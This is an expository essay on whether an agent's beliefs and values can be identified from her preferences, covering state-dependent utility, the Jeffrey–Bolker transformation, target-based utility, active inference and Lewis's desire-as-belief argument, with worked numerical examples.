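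A sixth axiom covers cases where the agent does not know the state. It is equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a comparison between two acts does not depend on states where both have the same result. The agent must then choose the act with the highest weighted sum of her utilities in each state. But the weights need not be probabilities. Mr Smith's choices show only that a pound counts twice as much if he survives as it does if he dies. A theorist can represent this with weights of 2 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.25, and neither pair adds up to 1. Dividing each pair by its sum would give 2/3 and 1/3, but Rubin's axioms give no reason to call these numbers his beliefs.

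Rubin compared the problem to a decision made by a group of people, each with a utility function whose scale is arbitrary. There is no generally accepted way to compare one person's units with another's, so a person's weight in the group's decision cannot be separated from the choice of that person's units. Each state in Rubin's theory corresponds to one of these people. Wechsler reports that Rubin still considered an agent who obeys his axioms to be a Bayesian, and that he did not forbid adding axioms that separate utility from probability. Rubin also did not expect people to know their own utilities exactly, since he thought that calculating them might require an infinitely fast computer that cost nothing to run.

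Wakker and Zank extend this approach to Savage's framework, with infinitely many states, for acts that pay money. They drop P4 and keep the sure-thing principle. The value of an act is then a sum of contributions from the states, and the theory does not split any contribution into a probability and a utility. The agent can still learn that some states do not obtain, in which case she removes their contributions and compares acts by what is left. This has the same effect on her choices as Bayes' rule, although she never had a prior probability.

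Information of this kind therefore does not help an observer choose between equivalent pairs. Karni and Schmeidler note that if two theorists attribute different priors to an agent, with utilities to match, and both apply Bayes' rule when an event occurs, they will arrive at different posteriors but predict the same preferences.

Karni and Schmeidler nevertheless see a use for a definite set of probabilities, because many results in economics depend on one. Kenneth Arrow, for example, proved that every risk-averse investor will put some money into a risky asset if and only if its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. If the investor's utilities may depend on the state, an economist can make the expected return positive or negative by choosing a different pair of probabilities and utilities. Karni and Schmeidler propose choosing the pair in which a small gain, added to the investor's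 current wealth, is worth the same in every state, and with that pair Arrow's result holds again.

For Mr Smith, this gives survival a probability of 2/3, although his credence is 1/2. Suppose an asset loses £1.50 if his wife lives and gains £2 if she dies. By his own credences, its expected return is 25p, but he will not buy it, because the gain would come when money is worth less to him. With probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the expected return is a loss of about 33p, which agrees with his refusal. These probabilities are therefore useful for predicting what he will buy, but Karni and Schmeidler warn that they do not necessarily represent his beliefs and may change when he becomes richer or poorer.

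### Repairs and what they cost

Other theorists have tried to recover the agent's actual beliefs by using more information than her choices between bets. In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested asking her to rank acts while supposing that the states have probabilities specified by the experimenter. The experimenter might ask Mr Smith to suppose that his wife has an even chance of survival. If he says that £100 on her survival would then be as good as £200 on her death, money is worth twice as much to him if she lives. Now suppose that, betting on his real opinion, he is indifferent between £100 on her survival and £600 on her death. The difference in value accounts for a factor of two in this six-to-one ratio, so his credences must account for the remaining factor of three, and he gives her survival a probability of 3/4.

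Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used a different kind of imaginary act, in which a random device determines both the state and the prize. Mr Smith would have to imagine, for example, a wheel that determines whether his wife lives and how much money he receives. His preferences among such wheels would show how much he values money in each state and how much he wants his wife to live. The theorist could then infer his credences from his ordinary bets, without assuming that any prize has the same value in every state.

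An experimenter cannot carry out either procedure by offering real choices. Mr Smith cannot give his wife an even chance of survival by supposing that she has one, and nobody will let him decide whether she lives by spinning a wheel. The theorist must rely on what Mr Smith says he would prefer, and assume that his utilities stay the same when he adopts the imaginary probabilities. Baccelli thinks that every complete solution will have a drawback of this kind, because it will need preferences that go beyond choices. He regards this as the main lesson of state-dependent utility for economists, whose official method is to infer what people believe and want from what they choose.

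Morris DeGroot, another statistician, had used a simpler approach. He took the relation "more likely than" as a basic notion, separate from preference, and derived numerical probabilities from it. In practice, this means asking Mr Smith whether he thinks his wife is more likely to live or to die. An honest answer would avoid all the difficulties with the value of money. But economists prefer bets, partly because they want to find the beliefs a person is prepared to act on, and an answer given with nothing at stake may not reveal them.

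In 1961 Drèze, who later published Aumann's letter, found a way to use real choices by considering agents whose acts can affect the state. Suppose a firm sells two products, and its manager will get a bonus if the one picked by a coin toss outsells the other. Each product is equally likely to sell more, but she can raise the chance for either to 60 per cent by promoting it. If she sees the coin first, she promotes the product it picked and has a 60 per cent chance of the bonus. If the toss comes after the sales figures, her chance is 50 per cent whatever she does. So she prefers an early toss. Anscombe and Aumann's axioms require her to be indifferent to the timing, and Drèze dropped that requirement. Karni explains that Drèze interpreted a preference for early tosses as a sign that the agent believes she can influence the state.

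If an agent can affect which state occurs, her efforts show how much she prefers one state to another. But this method does not work for the weather or anything else she cannot affect. Drèze drew the strange conclusion that an event's subjective probability has a precise definition only if the agent chooses that probability. The theorist also needs to know how unpleasant the effort is, because that unpleasantness can hide the effort's effect on the probabilities.

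Karni's own theory also depends on actions that affect what happens. He looks for bets whose payments exactly offset how good or bad the outcome is for the agent. For example, an insurance policy might leave a patient equally well off whether or not he has a heart attack. Information about his cholesterol should then make no difference to how he weighs a strict diet against an easy one, because he no longer has anything at stake in his health. An observer can therefore recognise such a policy from the patient's choices, without assuming in advance that equal payments have equal value. The theory does assume that the strength of his preferences between sums of money in a given state of health does not depend on his diet or test results. This is plausible for many patients but not all, since a strict diet may leave a man with fewer things he wants to buy.

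By 2019, most specialists agreed on two claims. The first was that the problem affects every theory of choice under uncertainty, including those in which agents do not maximise expected utility. The second was that choices can reveal beliefs only if the agent has some influence over the state. Robert Nau had concluded that probability makes sense only as a basic notion, and that the evidence for it is what people say. Baccelli set out to refute the two agreed claims, arguing that agents who do not maximise expected utility are less exposed to the problem, and that an observer can sometimes identify beliefs even when the agent has no influence over the state.

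Reweighting can change the preferences of an agent who considers a range of probabilities reasonable. Suppose her range for rain is 0.2 to 0.5, and she judges each act by whichever probability in that range is worst for it. A bet worth 10 units of utility in rain and 0 in dry weather is then worth 2 to her, so she prefers 2.1 units for certain. Now suppose we apply a factor of 4 to rain and 1 to dry weather. The range becomes 0.5 to 0.8, and utilities in rain fall to a quarter. By the same rule, the bet is now worth 1.25 and the certain prize only 0.84, so her preference reverses. This happens because she uses a different probability for each act, so the factors no longer cancel in the same way for both.

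Baccelli thinks his results show that the problem is more complicated than specialists had assumed, but no less embarrassing for the study of beliefs through choices.

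## What changes if the agent ranks events instead of acts?

Savage's theorem required Mr Smith to rank strange acts, such as one that gives him £100 as a widower in the state where his wife survives. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did without such acts in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. His agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the bridge", by how much she would like to learn that they are true. More than one belief–utility pair can still fit her ranking, but the theorist has much less freedom than before. Apart from the usual choice of scale and zero point, the equivalent pairs differ only in one number.

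### How the theory values an event

Each proposition corresponds to an event, which is the set of worlds where it is true. Jeffrey called the value of an event its desirability, V. It is the average value of the different ways the event could come about, weighted by how likely each would be if the event happened. For two events A and B that exclude each other:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

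Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with a refreshing swim with friends, which Savage had treated as a consequence with a value of its own. The swimmer might get cramp and drown. Suppose she has a 0.1 chance of cramp, and one cramp in fifty is fatal. Swimming without cramp is worth 10, surviving a cramp 0 and drowning −1,000. Cramp is then worth 0.02 × (−1,000) = −20, and the swim is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

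Averaging over all three possibilities at once also gives 7. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and thinks every theory of rational choice should have it. Savage's formula is sure to be correct only if the outcomes specify everything the agent cares about, which is rarely true of the small worlds people use in practice.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, states a theorem on when numerical probabilities and utilities exist for Jeffrey's theory and another on how far they are unique. The axioms assume that every event divides into smaller ones, as the swim does, so no event has a value independent of the agent's beliefs. She must also rank all the events except the impossible one, and her ranking must be continuous. Two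 further axioms do most of the work:

- Averaging: if A and B exclude each other and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks between them.
- Impartiality: suppose A and B exclude each other and are equally good. Take a third event C that excludes both and is better or worse than they are. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", the same must hold for any other event in place of C that excludes A and B.

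Impartiality lets an observer compare some probabilities. If C is better than both A and B, then the more likely A is, the more it lowers the value of "A or C". So if "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good, A and B must be equally likely. This result should not depend on which third event the observer uses.

Averaging is weaker than the independence axiom because the agent never has to consider arbitrary odds. Other theories require her to rank gambles like Broome's example, which brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin cannot control the weather, so to rank this gamble she has to imagine that the world works differently. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, adds that she can have beliefs about her own acts, since "I will pick up the pen" is a proposition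 like any other. Bolker was more cautious about how much the theory avoids, describing impartiality as a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles" in slides for a 1998 symposium on *The Logic of Decision*.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation

Adding a constant to every value leaves the ranking unchanged, so we can set the value of the certain event, which is true in every world, to 0. Good news then has a positive value and bad news a negative one. Now choose a number k and define

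P′(A) = P(A)(1 + kV(A))

V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + kV(A))

The number k has to be close enough to zero that 1 + kV(A) is positive for every event A. If k is positive, good news becomes more likely and bad news less likely. To compensate, good news becomes less valuable and bad news becomes worse.

To see why this works, let Q(A) = P(A)V(A). By the averaging formula, Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B) when A and B are mutually exclusive. Since P′(A) = P(A) + kQ(A), the new probabilities add in the same way. The certain event has a Q of 0, so its probability is still 1. The factor 1 + kV(A) cancels in the product P′(A)V′(A), leaving Q(A), so the new values also obey the averaging formula. The slope of V/(1 + kV) is 1/(1 + kV)², which is positive, so the new values increase with the old ones and the ranking of events stays the same.

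Joyce's version of Bolker's equations multiplies V′ by 1 + k as well, so an event worth 1 is still worth 1 afterwards. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, credit the logician Kurt Gödel with suggesting the structure of these equivalent pairs to Jeffrey.

The transformation is a special case of reweighting. If the agent ranks only acts, the factors can be any positive numbers. But an event's value is an average over only the worlds where it happens, so arbitrary factors would change the values of different events by different amounts. The ranking of events stays the same only if each world's factor is a constant plus a multiple of its value. Doubling the agent's odds that the number of stars is even therefore does not preserve the ranking. An agent who does not care about stars is indifferent between a dry day with an even number of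 them and a dry day with an odd number, but halving her utilities in the even worlds would make her prefer one to the other.

Samet and Schmeidler describe how the equivalent pairs differ, using the example of a researcher, Eve, who has sent a paper to a journal that will reject it, ask for a revision or accept it. The first two rows below use their figures, and the third applies the same transformation in the other direction. Each row sets the value of rejection to 0 and the value of acceptance to 1.

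| k | P(rejection) | P(revision) | P(acceptance) | Value of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

In all three rows, learning that the journal has made a final decision, either way, is as good for Eve as learning that it wants a revision. In the second row, for example, a final decision is worth (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. Eve is more optimistic in that row but also, in Samet and Schmeidler's term, more content, because acceptance is only a little better than a revision. Her preferences do not show whether she is more optimistic and more content or less optimistic and less content.

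But k must be between −2 and 2 to keep all the probabilities positive, so her credence in acceptance must be below 2/3, and her credence in a revision is always 1/3. No equivalent pair makes her 90 per cent sure of acceptance, although reweighting could have produced one if she had ranked only acts. Samet and Schmeidler also prove that the probabilities conditional on each outcome are fixed. For example, the chance that a particular editor handled the paper, given that the journal accepted it, is the same in every equivalent pair.

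### When the probabilities are unique

If the best events are worth almost M and the worst almost −m, k can be anything between −1/M and 1/m. If there is no upper limit to how good events can be, k cannot be negative. With k = −0.01, an event worth 200 would have a factor of −1 and so a negative probability. If there is no lower limit, k cannot be positive, for the same reason. So k has to be 0, which makes the probability function unique, only if the agent's values are unbounded in both directions.

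Joyce thinks a rational agent's values should be bounded, and cites a version of the St Petersburg paradox. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the agent wins 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite, so the game is worth more than any prize it offers. Bolker's axioms allow unbounded values but require each event's value to be finite, so an agent who obeyed them could not give such a game any positive probability. If Joyce is right, several belief–utility pairs will fit each rational agent.

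### Drawing events as arrows

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, proposed treating P and Q symmetrically by drawing each event A as a point with P(A) on the horizontal axis and Q(A) on the vertical. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, developed the geometry, and Abram Demski published an account of it in 2018.

An arrow from the origin to each point represents the corresponding event. If events A and B exclude each other, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B", because both P and Q add. An arrow's slope is Q divided by P, which is V, so the agent prefers the event whose arrow points further anticlockwise, regardless of its length.

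Nothing in her preferences determines where the axes go. A theorist can replace them with

P′ = aP + bQ

Q′ = cP + dQ

as long as ad − bc is greater than zero and P′ is positive for every event she considers possible. The first condition (a positive determinant, in the language of linear algebra) keeps the arrows in the same order. If ad − bc were negative, the picture would become its mirror image and her preferences would reverse. If the new probabilities add up to something other than 1, dividing P′ and Q′ by the total corrects this without changing any slope.

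All the permitted changes have this form. Doubling every utility sets d to 2, with a = 1 and b = c = 0. Adding a constant to every utility changes c. The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation has a = d = 1, b = k and c = 0, so it moves each point sideways by k times its height. Demski instead rotates the whole picture about the origin, which has the same effect apart from scale and zero point. This is why people on LessWrong call the transformation a rotation.

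The picture also shows why boundedness matters. Probabilities can be positive only if all the arrows lie on one side of some line through the origin, and a theorist can then measure probability by distance from that line. If the agent's values are unbounded in both directions, some arrows point almost straight up and others almost straight down, so the line must be the vertical axis. If the values are bounded, there is a gap between the arrows and the vertical axis, so the line can tilt. Bolker distinguishes the two cases in a similar way in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, and in his 1998 slides he called the uniqueness in the first case "classic" and in the second "weird".

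### A choice between two paths

Demski's example is an agent who can take a left path or a right path, and who may be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She thinks the worlds equally likely and has no idea yet which path she will take, so each of the four cases has a probability of 0.25. The last two columns apply the transformation with k = 0.5:

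| Path and world | Leads to | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Left path, Right World | swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right path, Left World | badlands | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right path, Right World | village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

Under the original description, going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. Under the new one, going left is worth 0.125/0.5625, or about 0.22, and going right −0.125/0.4375, or about −0.29. She goes left under both. The descriptions also agree if she first learns which world she is in, because the original ranking covers events such as "I go left in Right World".

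But her path is now evidence about which world she is in. She still gives Left World a probability of 0.5 overall, but that probability is 2/3 if she goes left and 2/7 if she goes right. A negative k would produce the opposite correlation, as does Demski's own version, which rotates the picture by 30 degrees.

One reader objected that this makes no sense as an account of a decision. He did not see what rule assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts, why she needs them to choose, or how her act could be correlated with a fact hidden from her. Demski agreed that the correlation is strange and said he had not expected it before working out the example. He replied that the probabilities of the acts do not affect the choice. This is correct, because V(left) averages only over the cases where she goes left. If she were already 90 per cent sure of going left, with the worlds still equally likely,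 going left would still be worth 0.25. Demski considers the correlation a counterintuitive consequence of the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. Savage's axioms exclude it, but Demski thinks this is cheating.

His reply works if the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, as Jeffrey originally recommended. Many philosophers reject that rule because of Newcomb's problem. In it, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the agent's account if he expected her to refuse a further $1,000, and nothing if he expected her to take it. Refusing would be good news, since it is a sign that the million is in the account, but it cannot cause the money to be there. Causal decision theorists, including Joyce, say that she should take the $1,000, because they judge acts by their likely effects.

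For a causal decision theorist, the correlation between path and world can change which path the agent takes. Suppose the left path is worth 1 in Left World and −0.9 in Right World, and the right path is worth −0.05 in both. If the four cases are equally likely, as before, going left is worth 0.05 and going right −0.05. With k = 0.5, the left path's values become 0.67 and −1.64, the right path's stay at about −0.05, and the probability of Left World rises to about 0.62. Going left is still the better news. But if the agent thinks her choice cannot affect which world she is in, she will weight the values by 0.62 and 0.38 for both paths. The left path is then worth about −0.21, less than the right path's −0.05, so she goes right. To preserve her original choice, the theorist would also have to describe her as believing that her path influences which world is actual.

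Broome and Joyce both separate Jeffrey's account of value from his rule for choosing. Broome says the causal objections may defeat Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision but do not harm it as a theory of valuation. Joyce rejects Jeffrey's rule but argues that causal decision theory needs Jeffrey's account of belief and desire. On their view, the transformation preserves the agent's judgements about which events would be better news, but those judgements need not settle what she should do.

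### What the ranking reveals about beliefs

Nesov showed that if an agent ranks events, a theorist cannot choose an arbitrary prior and adjust the utilities to fit, as is possible if the agent ranks acts. Suppose a raffle ticket will win a car, a bicycle or nothing, and its owner prefers them in that order. But she would rather hear "you have won the bicycle or nothing" than "you have won the car or nothing". If the three results were equally likely, the second message would have to be better, because both messages would leave an even chance of nothing and the car is better than the bicycle. So no utility function, combined with equal probabilities, can give her ranking.

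Her ranking makes sense if the car is unlikely. Let the car have a probability of 0.1 and a value of 4, the bicycle 0.45 and 2, and winning nothing 0.45 and 0. "Bicycle or nothing" is then worth 1, and "car or nothing" only about 0.73, because hearing it would mean that she had probably won nothing. After subtracting the average value of 1.3, we can apply the transformation, with k between about −0.37 and 0.77:

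| k | P(car) | P(bicycle) | P(nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

In every equivalent pair, the bicycle is more than twice as likely as the car, so an observer who knew her full ranking could be sure that she thinks so. Joyce calls the comparisons that hold in every equivalent pair her manifest confidence ranking. But whether she is more likely to win the car or nothing varies from pair to pair. Events at opposite ends of an agent's preference ranking tend to be the hardest to compare in this way.

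An observer would have trouble learning such a ranking, since the owner does not choose which prize she wins. Samet and Schmeidler suggest using what people say about their lives, including online, and perhaps brain measurements. They cite an experiment by Telpaz, Webb and Levy that recorded electrical signals from people's brains while they only looked at products. The signals helped predict which products they later chose. But preferences between products are far simpler than a ranking of all events, and Demski concedes that it might be a little absurd to expect an agent to have preferences between any two events.

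### Adding judgements of likelihood

Joyce's remedy is to give the agent a second ranking, of how confident she is in each proposition. In the raffle, if the observer already knows her preferences, one judgement from this ranking can be enough to fix k. It must be 0 if she thinks winning the bicycle and winning nothing are equally likely, and about 0.41 if she thinks winning the car and winning nothing are equally likely. Either judgement determines all her probabilities, and therefore her utilities up to scale and an added constant.

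In the general theorem, the confidence ranking satisfies Bruno de Finetti's axioms. It must be complete and transitive, it must place the certain event above the impossible one, and adding the same event to two others that exclude it must not change their order. C. Villegas proved in 1964 that these axioms determine a unique probability function if the ranking is also continuous and events can always be divided. Joyce adds conditions that link the two rankings. For example, suppose that X is at least as good as Y, and Z is better than both and excludes both. If "X or Z" is nevertheless worse than "Y or Z", the agent must be more confident in X than in Y, because X can lower the average more only by being more likely.

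Like DeGroot, Joyce does not try to derive beliefs entirely from preferences, and he thinks the attempt to do so was a mistake. If an agent's values are bounded, her preferences can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms while her beliefs break the laws of probability. For example, she could be more confident in X than in Y and also more confident in not-X than in not-Y, as long as her preferences do not settle whether X or Y is more likely.

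Joyce argues that an agent can have beliefs her preferences don't reveal. Otherwise, he reasons, people with milder desires could have fewer beliefs. He imagines a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire. She would have no preferences for an observer to study, but she could still consider some events unlikely and treat some facts as evidence for others.

Richard Bradley proposed an alternative in 1999 that relies on preferences alone. His agent also ranks conditional propositions, of the form "if X, then Y". His theorem yields unique degrees of belief, and desires that are unique up to scale and an added constant. Conditionals work somewhat like bets, since they let an observer attach equally good results to events that are not equally good themselves. Joyce objects that this requires too many such results, because Bradley assumes that for any propositions X and Y, there is some Z such that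 the agent is indifferent between X and "Y and Z".

Joyce had criticised a similar assumption in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his 1999 book. He concluded that no act could leave someone indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. It is equally hard to think of a Z that would make the asteroid as welcome as the peace. His theorem in that chapter combines preferences with judgements of likelihood, and applies to both causal decision theory and Jeffrey's original rule.

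Samet and Schmeidler recover a unique pair by bringing back Savage's acts. Eve's preferences about one journal leave k undetermined because rejection and acceptance are never equally good. But suppose another submission would lead to acceptance whether the first journal accepts her paper or rejects it. With that submission, the states where the first journal accepts and the states where it rejects are equally good, so the observer can use the impartiality test to compare their probabilities. The method assumes that Eve's judgements of likelihood do not depend on where she sends the paper. It also requires her to have preferences over every assignment of the three outcomes to states that gives each outcome some chance of occurring, including assignments that no real journal would produce.

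## Can every difference in values be rewritten as a difference in beliefs?

Reweighting and the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation change an agent's probabilities and utilities together. Taylor's essay also mentions a more extreme possibility, in which a theorist gives every agent the same goal of maximising a quantity called U. The agents then behave differently only because they disagree about how much U each act will produce in each world.

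Suppose the woman in the umbrella example has a neighbour who also thinks rain has a probability of 0.2. He minds carrying an umbrella less than she does, so carrying one has a utility of 9 for him and 6 for her. Leaving it at home is worth 8 to both of them, so he carries his umbrella and she leaves hers behind. The usual description is that they agree about the weather but have different tastes. In Taylor's version they share a taste for U, but she expects carrying an umbrella to produce 6 units of U and he expects 9.

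To do this for any agent, write E[U | a, w] for the amount of U she expects if she performs act a in world w, and set it equal to the utility she used to get from that outcome. The total she expects from the act is then

Σ P(w) × E[U | a, w] = Σ P(w) × U₀(o(a, w))

where U₀ is her original utility function. The right-hand side is her original expected utility, so she makes the same choices. Reweighting had to change the probability of rain. Here her beliefs about rain and every other ordinary fact stay as they were, and the whole difference goes into beliefs about one added variable. This works for any agent that maximises expected utility, since any table of utilities can serve as a table of expected amounts of U. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI alignment, uses a similar device when he asks readers to imagine an alien who pays people to make paperclips.) But Taylor does not say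 what U is.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

One way to make U more definite is to let it be 1 if the agent meets some target and 0 if she doesn't. She is unsure what the target is, and she tries to maximise her chance of meeting it. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that this can reproduce the choices of an agent who maximises expected utility over lotteries. The utility of an outcome x becomes the probability that x is at least as good as the target T:

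U(x) = P(x is at least as good as T)

In the umbrella example, dividing the utilities by 10 gives 0 for getting wet, 0.6 for carrying an umbrella and 1 for staying dry without one. We can read these numbers as the woman's beliefs about her target, with a 0.6 chance that carrying an umbrella meets it and a 0.4 chance that only staying dry without one does. Leaving the umbrella at home meets either target if the weather is dry and neither if it rains.

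| | P(target is a walk with an umbrella) | P(target is a dry walk without one) | P(carrying meets it) | P(leaving meets it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Her neighbour | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In the general proof, a theorist takes a utility function with an upper and a lower limit and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled function rises as outcomes get better, like a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is no higher than a given level. The theorist then defines T as a random quantity whose cumulative distribution function is the rescaled utility function.

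Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved the same for Savage's theory. If an agent obeys his axioms, nobody can tell from her preferences whether she is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. They also point out that utilities measured with lotteries are already probabilities. Bangkok's 0.75, for example, was the chance of Cardiff that the traveller found as good as Bangkok. Some decision theorists call such a number a preference probability rather than a real probability, because it does not correspond to any event that someone could observe. Bordley and LiCalzi supply the event, which is that Bangkok meets the traveller's target.

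Risk aversion can also be reinterpreted as a belief that the target is more likely to be low than high. Suppose someone's utility for prizes between £0 and £100 is proportional to the square root of the amount. A prize of £25 then has half the utility of £100, so on this interpretation she thinks there is an even chance that her target is £25 or less. A certain £50 meets the target with a probability of about 0.71, but an even chance of £100 and otherwise nothing meets it with a probability of only 0.5. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call such a benchmark pessimistic and compare it to Murphy's law, because the worst outcomes are the most likely. The word "pessimistic" is odd here, since a low target is easier to meet.

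The equivalence requires the target to be independent of the outcomes the agent is evaluating. Bordley and LiCalzi consider an investor whose target depends on inflation. If he needs a return of 4 per cent when inflation is low and 8 per cent when it is high, a return of 6 per cent is good enough only when inflation is low. His beliefs about the target then have the same effect as a state-dependent utility function. He may be able to remove the dependence by adjusting both the target and the return for inflation. Without independence, the target model is more general than expected utility, and *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) treats expected utility as a special case.

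### Preferences as expectations in active inference

Active inference, a theory of the brain and behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also represents preferences as probabilities. An agent in this theory has two probability distributions over what it may observe. Q gives its predictions if it follows a particular plan. C, which modellers call its prior preferences, gives a high probability to the outcomes it prefers. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is

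G = −Σ Q(o) log C(o) − I

where I is how much the agent expects its observations to tell it about their hidden causes. If it expects to learn nothing, I is 0, and the plan with the lowest G is the one that maximises expected utility, with log C(o) as the utility of outcome o. With a finite number of outcomes, a theorist can therefore turn any utility function into a set of "expectations" by making C(o) proportional to e raised to the power of the utility.

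An agent's choice can depend on the term I. Suppose C gives coffee a probability of 0.8 and tea 0.2. One machine always serves coffee, and another serves coffee 80 per cent of the time and tea otherwise. An agent that maximises the expected value of log C uses the reliable machine. But if the hidden cause is which drink the machine is about to serve, G is about 0.22 for the reliable machine and 0 for the other, so an active-inference agent uses the unreliable one. It gives up some coffee for the information it gets by seeing which drink comes out. The two agents would still choose differently if modellers called log C a utility function, because the difference comes from the value of information.

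Critics have asked why an animal that tries to avoid surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues reply that an animal doesn't expect to spend its life in a dark room, because it expects to eat and explore. The critics object that "expect" now means "want". An animal locked in a room without food has strong evidence that it will go hungry, and its predictions Q should reflect this. If its preferences C also followed the evidence, the animal would come to prefer hunger. For it to keep looking for food, C has to stay roughly the same despite the evidence, as a desire would.

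### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Philosophers have asked a similar question about motivation. David Hume held that no belief rationally requires a desire. His opponents say that some beliefs do, especially beliefs about what is good. David Lewis, who sided with Hume, imagined a philosopher voting on a job appointment. She likes Neiss and dislikes Meane, but she votes for Meane, who is slightly better at philosophy. An anti-Humean might say that she acted against all her desires because she believed that appointing Meane would be good. Lewis thought she also had a desire to appoint the best candidate, though not one she felt warmly about.

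In two papers, published in 1988 and 1996, Lewis used Jeffrey's decision theory to test the anti-Humean view. He wrote A° for the proposition that A would be good, and considered the thesis that a rational agent desires A exactly as much as she believes A°:

V(A) = P(A°)

with desires measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the thesis states a requirement of rationality, it must remain true when the agent changes her beliefs.

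Bradley and List (2009) set out the argument in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. In Jeffrey's theory, V(A) is an average over only the worlds where A is true, so learning A does not change it. But learning A replaces P(A°) with P(A°|A). If the thesis is true both before and after, these probabilities must be equal, so A and A° must be independent. Even if they are independent now, ordinary evidence can make them dependent.

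Suppose the voter has these beliefs before the vote:

| | Appointing Meane would be good | Appointing Meane would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Meane does not get the job | 0.3 | 0.2 |

She gives "appointing Meane would be good" a probability of 0.6, whether or not Meane gets the job, so according to the thesis she desires the appointment to degree 0.6. Then a colleague she trusts completely tells her that the committee will not appoint Meane if doing so would be good. This rules out the case in the top left. The other three probabilities add up to 0.7, so her credence that the appointment would be good, and therefore her desire for it, is now 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. But if she then learned that Meane had got the job, both would fall to 0. Jeffrey's theory does not allow her desire to change in this way.

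In *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), Hájek and Pettit note that replacing strict equality with near-equality or proportionality does not help, because the two sides of the equation can come to differ greatly.

Taylor's rewriting avoids the contradiction because it uses conditional beliefs. Let U be 1 if the committee makes a good appointment and 0 if it does not. The voter's desire for Meane's appointment is then the amount of U she expects given that Meane gets the job. After the colleague's remark, this amount is 0, and it is still 0 after she learns that Meane has got the job. Hájek and Pettit explain that Lewis divided his thesis into two equations, V(A) = P(A°|A) and P(A°|A) = P(A°), and blamed the contradiction on the second, which assumes independence.

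A related thesis is that people desire things in proportion to how good they expect them to be. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that this thesis is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. If both sides accepted it, it would not settle their dispute. However, Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that the thesis can satisfy three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. *Desire Expectation Invariance* argues that two versions of the thesis are consistent, as long as the content of propositions about value is not fixed.

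### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and List think that Lewis's original thesis can also hold if a theorist separates facts from values. They describe each world as a pair made up of all the ordinary facts and the truth about what is good. The probability of the world is the probability of its facts multiplied by the probability of its values. Learning a fact then never changes the agent's beliefs about value, so if A is purely factual and A° purely evaluative, they remain independent. Bradley and List do not count the colleague's remark to the voter as purely factual evidence, because it mixed fact and value.

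They admit that nobody can always keep facts and values apart in this way, and for cases where the two are correlated, they would drop the requirement that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. They imagine a decathlete who is good at the high jump and bad at the 100 metres. He prefers worlds where the standard of athletic merit favours jumpers. If he learned that he would run a fast 100 metres, he might prefer worlds where it favours sprinters. The reply is plausible for someone who cares about what the standards are, but it rejects part of the decision theory Lewis used.

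Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" depend on the agent's state of mind. If "this is good" means roughly "I approve of this", then A° is a different proposition for different people, and for one person at different times. Lewis's proof requires A° to stay the same while the agent's beliefs change, so it no longer applies. He had anticipated this reply and considered it "too easy". If a theorist may choose a new proposition every time, she can match a desire of 0.6 with any proposition with probability 0.6, such as that a biased coin will land heads. The match does not show that the proposition is about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that some established ethical theories limit the choice. For example, a consequentialist may say that the right act is the one that will do the most good according to the agent's own credences. Changing the agent's credences then changes what "right"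 means for her, for a reason unrelated to defending the equation.

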